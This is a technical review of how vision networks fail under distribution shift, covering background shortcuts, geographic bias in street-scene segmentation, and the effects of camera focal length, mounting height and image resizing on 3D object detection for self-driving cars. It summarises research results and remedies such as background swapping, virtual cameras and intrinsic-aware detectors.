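The most likely origin of the rumour is a question at a conference in the early 1960s. About fifty years later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on a network that detected tanks and suggesting that it had only learnt to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone confirmed this. Branwen thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the company Philco-Ford, whose program removed overall brightness from the photographs. The Army then classified the final reports,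 so no answer to the rumour was published.

One well-known network told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. Popular accounts often leave out that the researchers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people could spot the fault.

Thomas Dietterich's group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, so the bubbles varied with the class. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. In a competition to identify fish from photographs, networks could predict the species from the boat.

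Branwen argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, because real networks usually get worse in new settings without becoming useless. In a 2011 test by Torralba and Efros, a car-recognition program's score fell from 57% to 36% when they moved it from one photograph collection to another. Branwen adds that modern training programs randomly brighten, darken and recolour their images, so a network could hardly succeed by using brightness alone. That seems right about brightness but is less reassuring about scenery, because brightening a picture of a cow on grass doesn't remove the grass.

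### Measuring the effect of a mismatch

Researchers first demonstrated the problem by comparing usual and unusual backgrounds. In 2018 Beery, Van Horn and Perona popularised the example of a cow that a network recognises in a pasture but not on a beach. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues followed with ImageNet-9, a test that puts objects from nine broad classes on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Neither study showed how accuracy changes as the mismatch grows.

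Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured this with a benchmark called ImageNet-OOC1k. It draws on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers cut the objects out of test photographs and used software to fill the holes, checking each result by eye. This gave them 1,137 empty scenes and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects into 260 of the scenes to make 953,862 composite images.

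To grade the mismatch they needed a distance between classes. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. The distance is

D(i, j) = 1 − cos(angle between the lists for classes i and j)

which they averaged over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. For each scene, they ranked the classes by their distance from the object that had originally been there. In a scene that once held a jacamar, a tropical bird, another bird is a close match and a television a distant one.

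Bersch and colleagues then ran 35 existing models on the composites. Every model became less accurate as the mismatch between object and background grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched backgrounds, with an average fall of 14.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for the objects' size and position, and for some cut-outs being harder to recognise than others, a fall of 9.9 points remained. Visible seams around the pasted objects made almost no difference.

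Six representative models could also sometimes identify an object from the scene alone. With the object removed, they named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of their wrong guesses were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. When the researchers placed objects on plain black, white or random backgrounds, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs.

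Accuracy fell with mismatch on average, but it rose on 76 of the 260 backgrounds, and on 25 of those the trend was strong. The most harmful backgrounds were mainly natural, while the helpful or neutral ones were more often places such as roads, rooms and yards. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a forest creates stronger expectations about what belongs in it than a room does, though they have not tested this. If they are right, street scenery may mislead a network less than countryside does.

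The result also depends on how distance is defined. When the researchers ranked the same composites by how closely photographs of the two classes resembled each other, or by the classes' positions in a dictionary of concepts, accuracy fell and then recovered as distance increased. Accuracy declined steadily when distance reflected the features classifiers use to tell classes apart. This decline also appeared with three distance scales built from separately trained networks, so it does not result merely from testing models against their own weights.

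#### Objects found and then lost

Part of the problem arises late in the computation. A Vision Transformer, a common type of network, divides an image into patches and combines information from them into one answer. Bersch and colleagues applied the final layer of one such model, ViT-B/16, to each of its 196 patches separately to see which class each patch supported. They counted an object as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches gave its exact class but the final answer was wrong.

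This happened in 14.1% of the composites and made up about a third of the model's errors. In nearly all these cases the right class was among the model's top five answers, usually second. The remaining errors, where few or no patches gave the right class, accounted for most of the fall in accuracy as the mismatch grew.

A simple rule corrected some of these errors. It swaps the model's first answer for its second if their scores are close, their classes are dissimilar, and the patches for the second form a tighter cluster. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same images they used to measure the gain. With the same settings, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. The network therefore sometimes still contains information that identifies the object when its answer is wrong, but nobody has yet found a reliable way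 to use it to correct such errors.

### Is the background really to blame?

A network may do worse on animals in unusual places for reasons other than the background, since the animal may also be further away, in an odd pose or partly behind a branch. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) make this objection to CounterAnimals, a set of wildlife photographs split into an easy half and a hard half, which researchers had used to measure reliance on backgrounds.

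Researchers tested CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They grouped the patches of each image into regions, blocked each region in turn, and measured its contribution by how much the match with the description weakened. If the regions that contributed most to a wrong answer were mainly outside the animal, the researchers counted the error as background-driven.

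CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. It therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The background could also help CLIP, which correctly identified a water ouzel, a river bird, mainly from the water around it.

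This probably understates the role of backgrounds. If the spots on an animal's coat narrow the choice to jaguar or cheetah and dry grass then decides between them, the method can count the error as object-driven because most of the evidence came from the animal. The objection is also weaker against ImageNet-OOC1k, where pose and viewpoint did not change systematically with the background and the fall persisted after adjustment for size. The two findings are compatible, since mismatched backgrounds do cause errors but most errors in ordinary photographs have other causes.

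Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to separate these causes. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to give every object 20 different backgrounds, producing 33,000 images. They then made 11 further versions of each image, changing the object's size, angle or position, for a total of 396,000. With the new backgrounds alone, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may have made some objects harder to recognise.

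Shrinking the objects did the most damage, and it also increased reliance on the background:

| CLIP ViT-B/16 on COVAR | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by background |
|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New backgrounds, different viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New backgrounds, different size | 25.0% | 33.9% |

A new viewpoint reduced accuracy about as much as a change in size did, but the background's share of the errors stayed almost the same. That share rose with smaller objects in all 18 CLIP-type models that the researchers tested, and it roughly doubled in most of them. Larger models were more accurate but not reliably less dependent on backgrounds. The effect of object size is the most worrying background result for driving systems, because a pedestrian is small in the image at the distance where early detection is most useful.

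### When the background is good evidence

A model should not ignore everything but the object, because the background can help to identify it. If a parked van hides all of a person except a hat, the pavement is a good reason to expect a person. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a bear whose facial markings are partly out of view, where the surroundings help to identify the species. Surroundings also help with fungi, because many species grow only in particular habitats. In the paper, a network trained and tested on cropped pictures of fungi scored 45.0%, against 47.6% for one that used whole photographs.

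In the bus example, the weight on the street should be 2.94 as long as the street is a correct cue 95% of the time. In a city where it is correct half the time, the weight should be ln 1, which is zero. So a background cue is legitimate evidence if it is about as reliable where the model is used as it was in training. People walk on pavements in both Singapore and Oslo, but the greenery behind them in Singapore is not a reliable cue in Oslo. A network trained only in Singapore cannot learn which of these two patterns will hold elsewhere.

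### Large vision-language models

CLIP's successors can discuss an image and follow instructions about it. Roder and Schweighofer told one of them, the 2025 model Qwen3-VL-Thinking, to ignore the background in images from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The instruction raised accuracy substantially, but the model was still right about only 70.6% of the images in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 86.5% overall.

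On pictures of four dog breeds in various settings, the model's worst-group accuracy ranged from 73% to 86%, and CLIP's ranged from 80% to 92%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are very common in such models' training data, and that the breeds are not strongly associated with particular backgrounds there. This fits the log-odds account, in which a model with many reliable cues from the object relies little on the background.

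The effect therefore persists in at least one large vision-language model in 2026, though it is weaker than in a small network trained on a narrow dataset. This evidence comes from only one model, and newer ones may do better. A low score for the worst combination may also be partly due to birds that are hard to classify on any background.

### Streets on six continents

*Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well street-scene models work in unfamiliar places. It ran four models trained on Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets, on 10,547 images from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from six continents.

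The task was to outline and classify every vehicle and person. For each real object, the researchers took the prediction of the same class that overlapped it best and measured the overlap from 0 to 1. An object scored 0 if the model missed it or gave it the wrong class. They then rescored the same predictions after merging similar classes: cars with buses and trucks, motorcycles with bicycles, and riders with other people. A bus that a model had outlined well but called a car would now get a high score.

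The table gives average overlaps for one of the models, which uses a network called Swin-L.

| Class | Europe | Africa | Europe, classes merged | Africa, classes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Bicycle | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
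| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

Buses were affected most, almost entirely because the model mislabeled them. Merging the classes removed about 90% of the variation in bus scores between continents. For other affected classes, the reduction ranged from 10% for bicycles to 47% for riders. Many African buses are minibuses, which look like large European cars and vans, and many motorcycles in Africa and Asia have thin wheels like a bicycle's. People and cars, which matter most for avoiding collisions, scored nearly as well in Africa as in Europe.

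So the errors seem to come more from the look of the vehicles than from the scenery behind them. But Nair and colleagues did not vary the background separately, and the cameras probably differed too. Moving from rural to urban roads has the same problem, because traffic and road layout change along with the scenery. Only 154 of the images came from Africa, and they contained 80 buses. The researchers also left out objects that covered less than 0.01% of the image, about 200 pixels in a two-megapixel picture. Based on COVAR, one would expect these distant objects to cause the most trouble.

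The gap also varies between models. An older detector, Faster R-CNN, did slightly better on African buses than on European ones, with average overlaps of 0.36 and 0.30.

Nair and colleagues recommend broader classes, such as "four-wheeler", for models used far from where they were trained. This is sensible for braking, but a driving system also has to predict what other vehicles will do. A bus pulls in at stops, and a motorcycle accelerates much faster than a bicycle. The example car might well detect a snowplough in Oslo as a large vehicle and still be wrong about how it will move.

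### Swapping the backgrounds

The direct remedy for a shortcut is to break the link between object and background in the training images. Roder and Schweighofer automate this. People roughly mark the objects in a few hundred images on a coarse grid, and a small network learns from these to mark objects in the rest. An image generator fills the hole left when each object is cut out. During training, the program repeatedly pastes objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the class.

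In the hardest version of Waterbirds, every training image showed a land bird on land or a water bird on water. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with swapping backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer also made a synthetic set of saloon cars, minivans, SUVs and pickups, in which the vehicle types exchange surroundings between training and testing. Swapping backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst combination in this set from 9.5% to 87.2%. An earlier method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg also alters the backgrounds but needs an exact outline of every object. It reached 79.1% on the birds and 87.5% on the vehicles.

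Several methods try to limit the influence of the background without making new images, for instance by giving extra weight to the groups on which a network does worst. On both datasets these did worse than ordinary training or only slightly better, because the training images contained no exceptions to the usual pairing of subject and background. Stronger random changes to the images, including blending pictures together and altering their colours, reduced the worst-group accuracy on the birds from 33.4% to 15.9%, so variety in the training images evidently helps only if it breaks that pairing.

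The quality of the filled-in background hardly matters. Filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered the result by only about two points compared with using a proper generator. Marking too little of the object was much more harmful, probably because parts of the bird remained in the "background" and still indicated the correct answer.

For the example car, swapping backgrounds within the existing footage would show buses away from bus lanes and pedestrians away from hedges, but every new background would still be tropical. The car's makers would also need pictures of northern streets. These could be empty and unlabelled, which would make them far cheaper to collect than labelled traffic. The pasted pedestrians would still have Singapore's light on them, and some would stand in impossible places, since the method does not check that an object fits its new surroundings. All the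 gains so far are in naming the main object in a picture, which is easier than finding many objects in a crowded street.

### Judging the object and the whole image separately

Swapping backgrounds teaches a network to ignore the background even when it would help. Janouskova and colleagues keep evidence from both the object and the background but process the two separately. A detector draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, and a classifier then gives one answer for the best box and another for the whole image. The program keeps the answer with the higher confidence, after adjusting for how clearly the box seems to contain an object.

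The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a standard classifier, ConvNeXt. For the fungi and the dogs, the network that evaluated the boxes had extra training on cropped images.

| Test images | Whole image | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Hard ImageNet (objects with strong ties to their background) | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
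| Fungi | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Dogs, with backgrounds changed after training | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

Using both answers was never worse than using the whole image alone in these five tests. But with SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, it lost 1.3 points on Hard ImageNet, where the detector often failed to find the right object. On rare backgrounds, cropping each picture to its centre without a detector raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.7%, so most of the method's gain there may come from making the animal larger in the image. This agrees with what COVAR showed about small objects.

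Keeping the context reduced the benefit of cropping for the dogs, because their backgrounds in the test were misleading. Cropping had gained 56 points, but consulting the whole image lost 11 of them. Similarly, a car in an unfamiliar city would do better to rely on the crop when a pedestrian is in full view, and on the wider scene when a parked van hides all but the pedestrian's hat.

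## Field of view, focal length and aspect ratio

A new camera would change the size, shape and position of every object in the example car's images, even if the car never left its home streets. The resulting errors are the easiest to predict because the car's makers choose the camera and its effects follow from simple geometry.

### From metres to pixels

Light from a pedestrian's head and feet crosses at the lens and spreads out again behind it, which forms two triangles of the same shape. The image is therefore smaller than the pedestrian in the same proportion as the sensor is closer to the lens:

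image height = focal length × real height ÷ distance

The focal length is the distance between the lens and the sensor. If it is measured in pixel widths, the formula gives the image height in pixels. For example, a 6 mm lens on a sensor with pixels 0.003 mm wide has a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 30 m away is 57 pixels tall. At 2,000 pixels, the same pedestrian is 113 pixels tall. In the first camera's images, people that tall are 15 m away, so a model trained on those images will put this one at 15 m. In general:

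estimated distance = true distance × (training focal length ÷ new focal length)

Moving to the longer lens makes the car brake too early. Moving to a focal length of 500 pixels is more dangerous, because the pedestrian 30 m away then seems 60 m away.

Focal length also sets the field of view, the angle of the scene that the camera takes in:

field of view = 2 × arctan(image width ÷ (2 × focal length))

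An image 1,920 pixels wide covers 88° at a focal length of 1,000 pixels but only 51° at 2,000, so a lens that magnifies more shows less of the pavement on either side.

Public driving datasets differ widely in focal length. *Cross-Dataset Sensor Alignment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a focal length of 2,070 pixels for Waymo Open and 552 for KITTI-360, a later dataset from the same city as KITTI. The pedestrian at 30 m would be 117 pixels tall in Waymo Open and 31 in KITTI-360.

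### Fitting the picture to the network

Many networks accept only one size of input, often a square, while most cameras produce wide rectangular images. A program can squash, crop or pad the image to fit.

Squashing a 1,920 × 1,080 frame into a 640 × 640 square divides widths by 3 but heights by 1.7, so every object's width-to-height ratio falls to 0.56 of its true value. In a 4:3 frame squashed into the same square, the ratio falls to 0.75 of its true value. The same car therefore looks 25% narrower for its height in the image from the wider frame. Seen from behind, a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall appears taller than it is wide in both images.

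Squashing an image in effect gives it two focal lengths, one horizontal and one vertical. Some public datasets already have this property. Cheng and Elder's *VCSeg* lists focal lengths of 862 pixels horizontally and 1,141 vertically for CamVid, an early British road dataset. The ratio is 0.76, about what squeezing a 16:9 picture into a 4:3 frame would produce.

Cropping keeps objects in proportion but discards the sides of the picture. Padding, or letterboxing, shrinks the whole frame until it fits and fills the rest of the square with a blank border. The table compares the three methods for a 1,920 × 1,080 frame with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the pedestrian at 30 m.

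| Method | Pedestrian's height | Width-to-height ratio | Field of view | Blank input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squash | 34 pixels | 0.56 of the true ratio | 88° | none |
| Crop to the central square | 34 pixels | true | 57° | none |
| Pad | 19 pixels | true | 88° | 44% |

Cropping the image from a car's forward camera is risky because people step into the road from the sides. Padding keeps them in view but makes them much smaller, especially when the frame is wide. *SkySeaLand* (2026), a set of satellite images mostly three times as wide as they are tall, gives the example of a picture that fills only 640 × 213 pixels of a square input, leaving two thirds of it blank.

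The few direct comparisons mostly favour padding over squashing, but only slightly. In *Obstacle Detection for BVLOS Drones* (2021), a detector averaged 86.1 with padding and 78.4 with squashing under one training recipe, but both scores had a standard deviation of nearly 7 points. Padding also improved results by 3.5% in *Exploration of an End-to-End Automatic Number-plate Recognition neural network for Indian datasets* (2022), but the model, trained on Chinese number plates, remained very inaccurate on Indian ones. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) compares squashing with cropping for locating the main object, and the scores differ by only 0.6%.

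Squashing probably does little harm when every training and test image has the same shape, because the network learns what narrow cars look like. It causes problems when images come from a camera with a different aspect ratio, and a benchmark can fail to reveal this. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes a network whose input has the same 3:2 shape as the images in a public ultrasound dataset, so squashing and padding give identical results there. With images from a cheap handheld probe, squashing compresses the baby's head about 2.3-fold along one axis.

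That paper's solution is to run the network twice. The first run uses a padded image to find the head's approximate position, and the second uses a window of the right shape cut from the full-resolution image. On a car, this would add computing time to every frame, and the second run would not examine a distant pedestrian whom the first run missed.

### Why distance suffers more than labels

Through a lens with twice the focal length, a pedestrian at 30 m looks much like a pedestrian at 15 m did through the old lens, and the training images contain plenty of people at 15 m. The label "pedestrian" is still correct, but a distance estimate of 15 m is now wrong. A new focal length is therefore largely a covariate shift for a model that labels objects and a concept shift for one that estimates distance, and more footage from the old camera would not correct the distance estimates. The camera's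 specification gives the focal length, which would resolve the ambiguity, but the image contains only indirect hints of it.

A wider lens makes distant objects smaller and changes the layout of the scene, so networks label images somewhat less accurately. Cheng and Elder tested how well four networks trained on Cityscapes, whose images are 49° wide, could find the road surface. The overlap with the true road was 74% to 79% on CamVid (58°) but 62% to 71% on KITTI (81°). KITTI shows dry German streets, as Cityscapes does, so the camera is a likely cause of the lower overlap.

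Scores for distance also fall sharply because the tests are strict. A 3D detector has to place a box around each object in space, and one common test requires the box to overlap the true one by at least 70%. Suppose a detector gets the size of a 4 m long car exactly right but places it d metres too far forward:

overlap = (4 − d) ÷ (4 + d)

The overlap drops below 0.7 once d exceeds about 0.7 m, an error of only 2.4% for a car 30 m away. A detector that finds every car but misplaces each by a metre can therefore score near zero in 3D, even though these errors matter much less for braking than missing the cars would.

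### One detector at six focal lengths

Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of focal length by zooming digitally. They trained the 3D detector DETR3D on Waymo images with a focal length of 2,070 pixels, then enlarged or shrank the test images, so the streets, light and vehicles stayed the same. They scored the detector from 0 to 100, allowing some error in distance.

| Focal length of test images (pixels) | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,780 | 2,070 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
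|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 57.7 | 18.8 | 3.3 |

At 1,780 pixels the projection formula predicts distances 16% too long, and this was enough to remove more than three quarters of the score.

The researchers also trained a detector on one dataset, KITTI-360, and tested it on another, KITTI. It scored 3.2, although both datasets come from Karlsruhe. After they resized all the images to a focal length of 2,070 pixels, it scored 34.6, slightly more than a detector trained on KITTI itself.

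Extra training data helped little until all images were resized to the same focal length. Without resizing, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 1.1 on Waymo images. Adding a second dataset raised the score to 5.2, but adding three more lowered it to 3.3. With resizing, the detector scored 23.4 when trained on nuScenes alone and 44.7 when trained on all five datasets.

Resizing is simple but can require much more computation. Enlarging KITTI-360 images to a focal length of 2,070 pixels gives the network 14 times as many pixels to process without adding any detail. Shrinking the images in the other datasets instead would lose detail.

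### Mounting height and tilt

A network can also judge distance from where an object touches the road. If the road is flat and the camera level:

pixels below the horizon = focal length × camera height ÷ distance

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is 1.5 m above the road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 m away appear 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is 1 m above the road, they appear only 33 pixels below it, which would correspond to a distance of 45 m for a camera at 1.5 m.

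Tilting the camera down by 1° has about the same effect, because it moves everything up the picture by 17 pixels. Hard braking, when the distance matters most, can tip a car's nose down by a degree or so and make the pedestrian seem further away.

A change in camera tilt is easier to correct than a change in camera height. Tilting the camera moves near and far objects in the picture by about the same number of pixels, so a program can undo it without knowing how far away anything is. Lowering the camera moves near objects much more than far ones, so a program needs to know their distances to undo it.

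Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, measured the effect of camera height in the CARLA simulator. They trained a detector, GUP Net, on images taken from the height of a passenger car, then tested it with the camera raised by 0.76 m. Its precision score fell from 53.8 to 7.2 with a required overlap of 70%, and from 76.5 to 41.0 with a required overlap of 50%.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced parts of the detector's output with the true values. Correct object sizes left the score at 7.2, while correct distances raised it to 39.0 and correct positions in all three directions raised it to 80.7. The detector's distances were on average 0.63 m too short. An estimate based only on where objects touch the road would have been wrong by several metres at typical distances, so the network was probably also using apparent size.

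Kumar and colleagues propose averaging the network's distance estimate with one calculated from the road surface and the camera's known height. In their tests, the two estimates erred in opposite directions as the camera height changed, and averaging them improved results at new heights by more than 45%. Their proof that the calculated distance must err this way is unconvincing, because it drops a term as important as the one it keeps. With exact inputs, the calculation gives the right distance from any height, so the errors they observed may instead come from misjudging where each object touches the road. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) acknowledges that the method does not fully solve the problem.

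### The same streets from different vehicles

Carmakers face all these changes whenever they put one vision model into several kinds of vehicle. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CamShift to measure the effect. They recorded 850 scenes in the CARLA simulator, using six cameras placed as on an SUV and, simultaneously, six placed as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras were 50 cm lower and closer together, but had the same lenses.

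The table gives results on the subcompact's images. The score is mean average precision, from 0 to 100, and the position error is the average distance between the predicted and true centres of detected objects.

| Detector | Score, trained on subcompact | Score, trained on SUV | Position error, trained on subcompact | Position error, trained on SUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 0.45 m | 0.61 m |
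| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 0.49 m | 0.62 m |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 0.67 m | 0.89 m |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 0.62 m | 1.05 m |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 0.74 m | 1.25 m |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 0.61 m | 1.22 m |

Moving from the subcompact to the SUV caused a similar loss, and the average over both directions was 19.6 points. The two BEVFormer versions lost only about 7 points. BEVFormer lays a fixed grid over the ground around the car and uses the known position of each camera to find the pixels that show each cell. Embacher and colleagues think this keeps it from depending on one camera layout. PETR and StreamPETR learn much of the link between pixels and positions from the training images, and this link no longer holds when the camera positions change.

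Detectors also work better with a higher camera. Those trained and tested on images from the SUV scored 3.4 points higher than those trained and tested on images from the subcompact, because parked cars hide less of the street from a higher viewpoint.

Unlike CamShift, *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) varies the lenses. Its simulation is also larger, with 115 scenes rendered using 14 camera arrangements on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine. Five of the arrangements each change one property of a basic set of eight cameras on an SUV, such as the cameras' positions, angles or number.

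Widening the cameras' field of view from 65° to 90° while keeping the images 1,280 pixels wide reduces the focal length from about 1,005 pixels to 640. A model trained at 65° that judges distance by size would then put everything 57% too far away. Three of the four detectors tested failed almost completely when the field of view differed from that in training.

Bader and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mounting position matters most. They fitted a formula that predicts the loss of accuracy from the differences between two camera arrangements, and position received the largest weight. But the formula adds differences in distance and angle without putting them on a common scale, so the weights depend partly on the units. Their own check also suggests that field of view matters more than position for two of the detectors. For these two, leaving out position hardly changed how well the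 formula ranked the losses, while leaving out field of view roughly halved the correlation. In the same check, position mattered most for PETR.

They also trained one detector on a mixture of six arrangements, keeping the total number of images the same. On three new arrangements, it still scored 38%, 71% and 48% below detectors trained on those arrangements. Even on familiar cameras, the four detectors averaged only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these percentages may not apply to stronger systems.

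### Correcting for the camera

The simplest remedy is to mount the same cameras at the same height and angle on every car. If a car's shape prevents this, developers can change the images, the predicted distances, the network's inputs or the training data.

#### Warping images to a virtual camera

A virtual camera is an imagined standard camera to which a program converts the images from all real ones. In VCSeg, Cheng and Elder use it to label the road surface:

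1. From the real camera's focal length, height and tilt, the program calculates where the line of sight through each pixel meets a flat road.
2. It works out where that point on the road would appear to a virtual camera 1.38 m above the ground with a 101° view.
3. It fills the parts of the virtual image that the real camera did not cover, by extending the colours at the picture's edge outwards from the road's vanishing point.
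4. The network labels the virtual image, and the program converts the labels back to the original view.

Cheng and Elder used five road datasets, training on four and testing on the fifth each time. The average overlap between the predicted and true road rose from 50.1% to 62.3%. When they also corrected the tilt and sideways angle of each individual image, the overlap reached 71.1%. This second correction helped most on two Canadian dashcam datasets whose drivers had repeatedly removed and remounted the camera.

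The conversion took more than six seconds per image on an old desktop computer, nearly all of it spent finding the straight lines used to locate the vanishing point. Leaving the gaps blank instead of filling them lowered the score by 13.4 points.

A more basic limit is that step 1 assumes everything lies on the road. This is fine for road markings, but pedestrians extend above the road, so the program stretches or shifts them when the camera's position has changed. Other methods project the scene onto a sphere or cylinder, but according to Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, that also distorts the scene's three-dimensional structure.

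#### Rescaling the predicted distance

A program can leave the image alone and correct the answer. The network predicts distances as if every camera had the same virtual focal length, and the program then calculates:

corrected distance = predicted distance × (real focal length ÷ virtual focal length)

For the pedestrian who seemed to be 15 m away, this gives 15 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 30 m. The method adds negligible computation. However, it works only with networks that predict distance as a separate step, and it does not correct for a change in the camera's mounting height.

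Zheng and colleagues found that, after rescaling, BEVDet predicted distances correctly but put objects at the wrong height above the ground. A version trained on Waymo averaged 0.1 on the other five datasets without rescaling and 3.6 with it. When they also aligned the point from which each dataset measures positions, the score rose to 12.3, which is still poor.

#### Giving the network the camera's parameters

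A network that receives the focal length as an input can learn how size and distance relate for different lenses. Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026) present such a detector, MonoIA, in *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*. They resize the training images to imitate focal lengths of 700, 900, 1,100 and 1,300 pixels. For each focal length, a language model writes 24 short descriptions of how the lens affects a picture, such as making the background look compressed. CLIP's text encoder turns each set of descriptions into a list of numbers, which the detector adds to its image features. If a focal length falls between two of the four, MonoIA blends the lists for those two.

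At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which was not used in training, MonoIA scored 22.7 and MonoCoP, the detector it builds on, scored 17.7. At 1,400 pixels, outside the training range, the scores were 17.0 and 11.1. On ordinary KITTI images, supplying the focal length as a plain number gave a score of 22.2, compared with 24.4 for the descriptions.

The addition gives a network of 42.5 million parameters another 0.13 million, with no measurable increase in computation. It requires accurate calibration, since an error of 15 pixels in a focal length of 750, or 2%, lowered MonoIA's score from 24.1 to 19.0. Resizing also only approximates a real change of lens.

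When Zhang and colleagues added nuScenes to the training data, MonoIA's score on KITTI rose from 24.4 to 26.5. MonoCoP's score fell from 24.0 to 17.3 with the same addition, and rescaling the distances brought it back to 23.2.

Giving a network its cameras' parameters can increase its errors when the cameras move, if all the training data come from one set of cameras. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tested networks that plan a car's path directly from its camera images. Their own network also receives the 3D position of every pixel, calculated from the camera's parameters. When they moved the cameras forward by 1 m, the average error in its planned path rose from 0.49 m to 6.61 m, because the new values were outside the range it had learned from. The error was only 0.51 m when they used the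 same moved images with the old, now incorrect, camera positions.

These path errors come from recordings, not closed-loop tests, and are a poor guide to driving quality. A simple network that ignores the cameras had the lowest error, 0.29 m.

#### Re-rendering old footage

Developers can re-render recorded footage as a new camera would have filmed it and keep the old labels, much as LightSim re-renders a recorded street under a different sky. Embacher and colleagues did this with the SUV footage in CamShift. Training on the re-rendered images cut the average loss on the subcompact from 18.5 points to 7.8. StreamPETR improved from 17.3 to 44.8, while BEVDet gained only 0.1.

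The reconstruction took about 1.5 hours of training per scene, or over 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes. It also needs a labelled 3D box around every moving object. The rendered images are slightly worse than real ones, and detectors trained and tested on them scored about 5 points lower even with no change of camera.

If the new camera's position is not known in advance, developers can render training views from many positions. Hashimoto and colleagues compared their planner with VR-Drive, which trains on views from randomly chosen camera positions. VR-Drive's path error was 0.60 m with the original cameras and at most 0.72 m in five tests with altered camera height, tilt or forward position.

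CoIn3D re-renders images and also gives the network camera parameters. The rendering needs no training because it builds each scene from lidar points and colours them from the photographs. For every pixel, the network receives the focal length, the distance to the road, how quickly that distance grows from one row to the next, and the line of sight. It divides its image features by the square of the focal length, since doubling the focal length makes an object cover four times as many pixels.

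Kuang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes and tested it on cars in Waymo images:

| Training on nuScenes | Score on Waymo (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified detector | 0.040 |
| Re-rendered images only | 0.041 |
| Camera parameters only | 0.215 |
| Both | 0.381 |

Training on varied images did not help by itself. Without the focal length, the network cannot distinguish between pedestrians who appear the same size but are at different distances. Zhang and colleagues also found no benefit when they trained MonoCoP on resized images without their lens descriptions. Its score on ordinary images fell from 23.6 to 21.7.

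CoIn3D reaches about 70% of the 0.552 scored by a detector trained on Waymo itself. The remaining gap reflects differences in streets and vehicles as well as cameras. The example car's makers could not use the method on their existing footage, because the rendering needs lidar recordings and labelled objects. They would have to send out a survey car with lidar, although the cars they sell could still drive using only cameras.

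## Resolution, exposure and image processing

Two cameras with the same field of view, mounted at the same spot on a car, can record very different images of a pedestrian. One may have more pixels, keep its shutter open longer or brighten the shadows. A network receives only the resulting pixel values, so any of these differences can affect its accuracy.

### From the lens to the stored image

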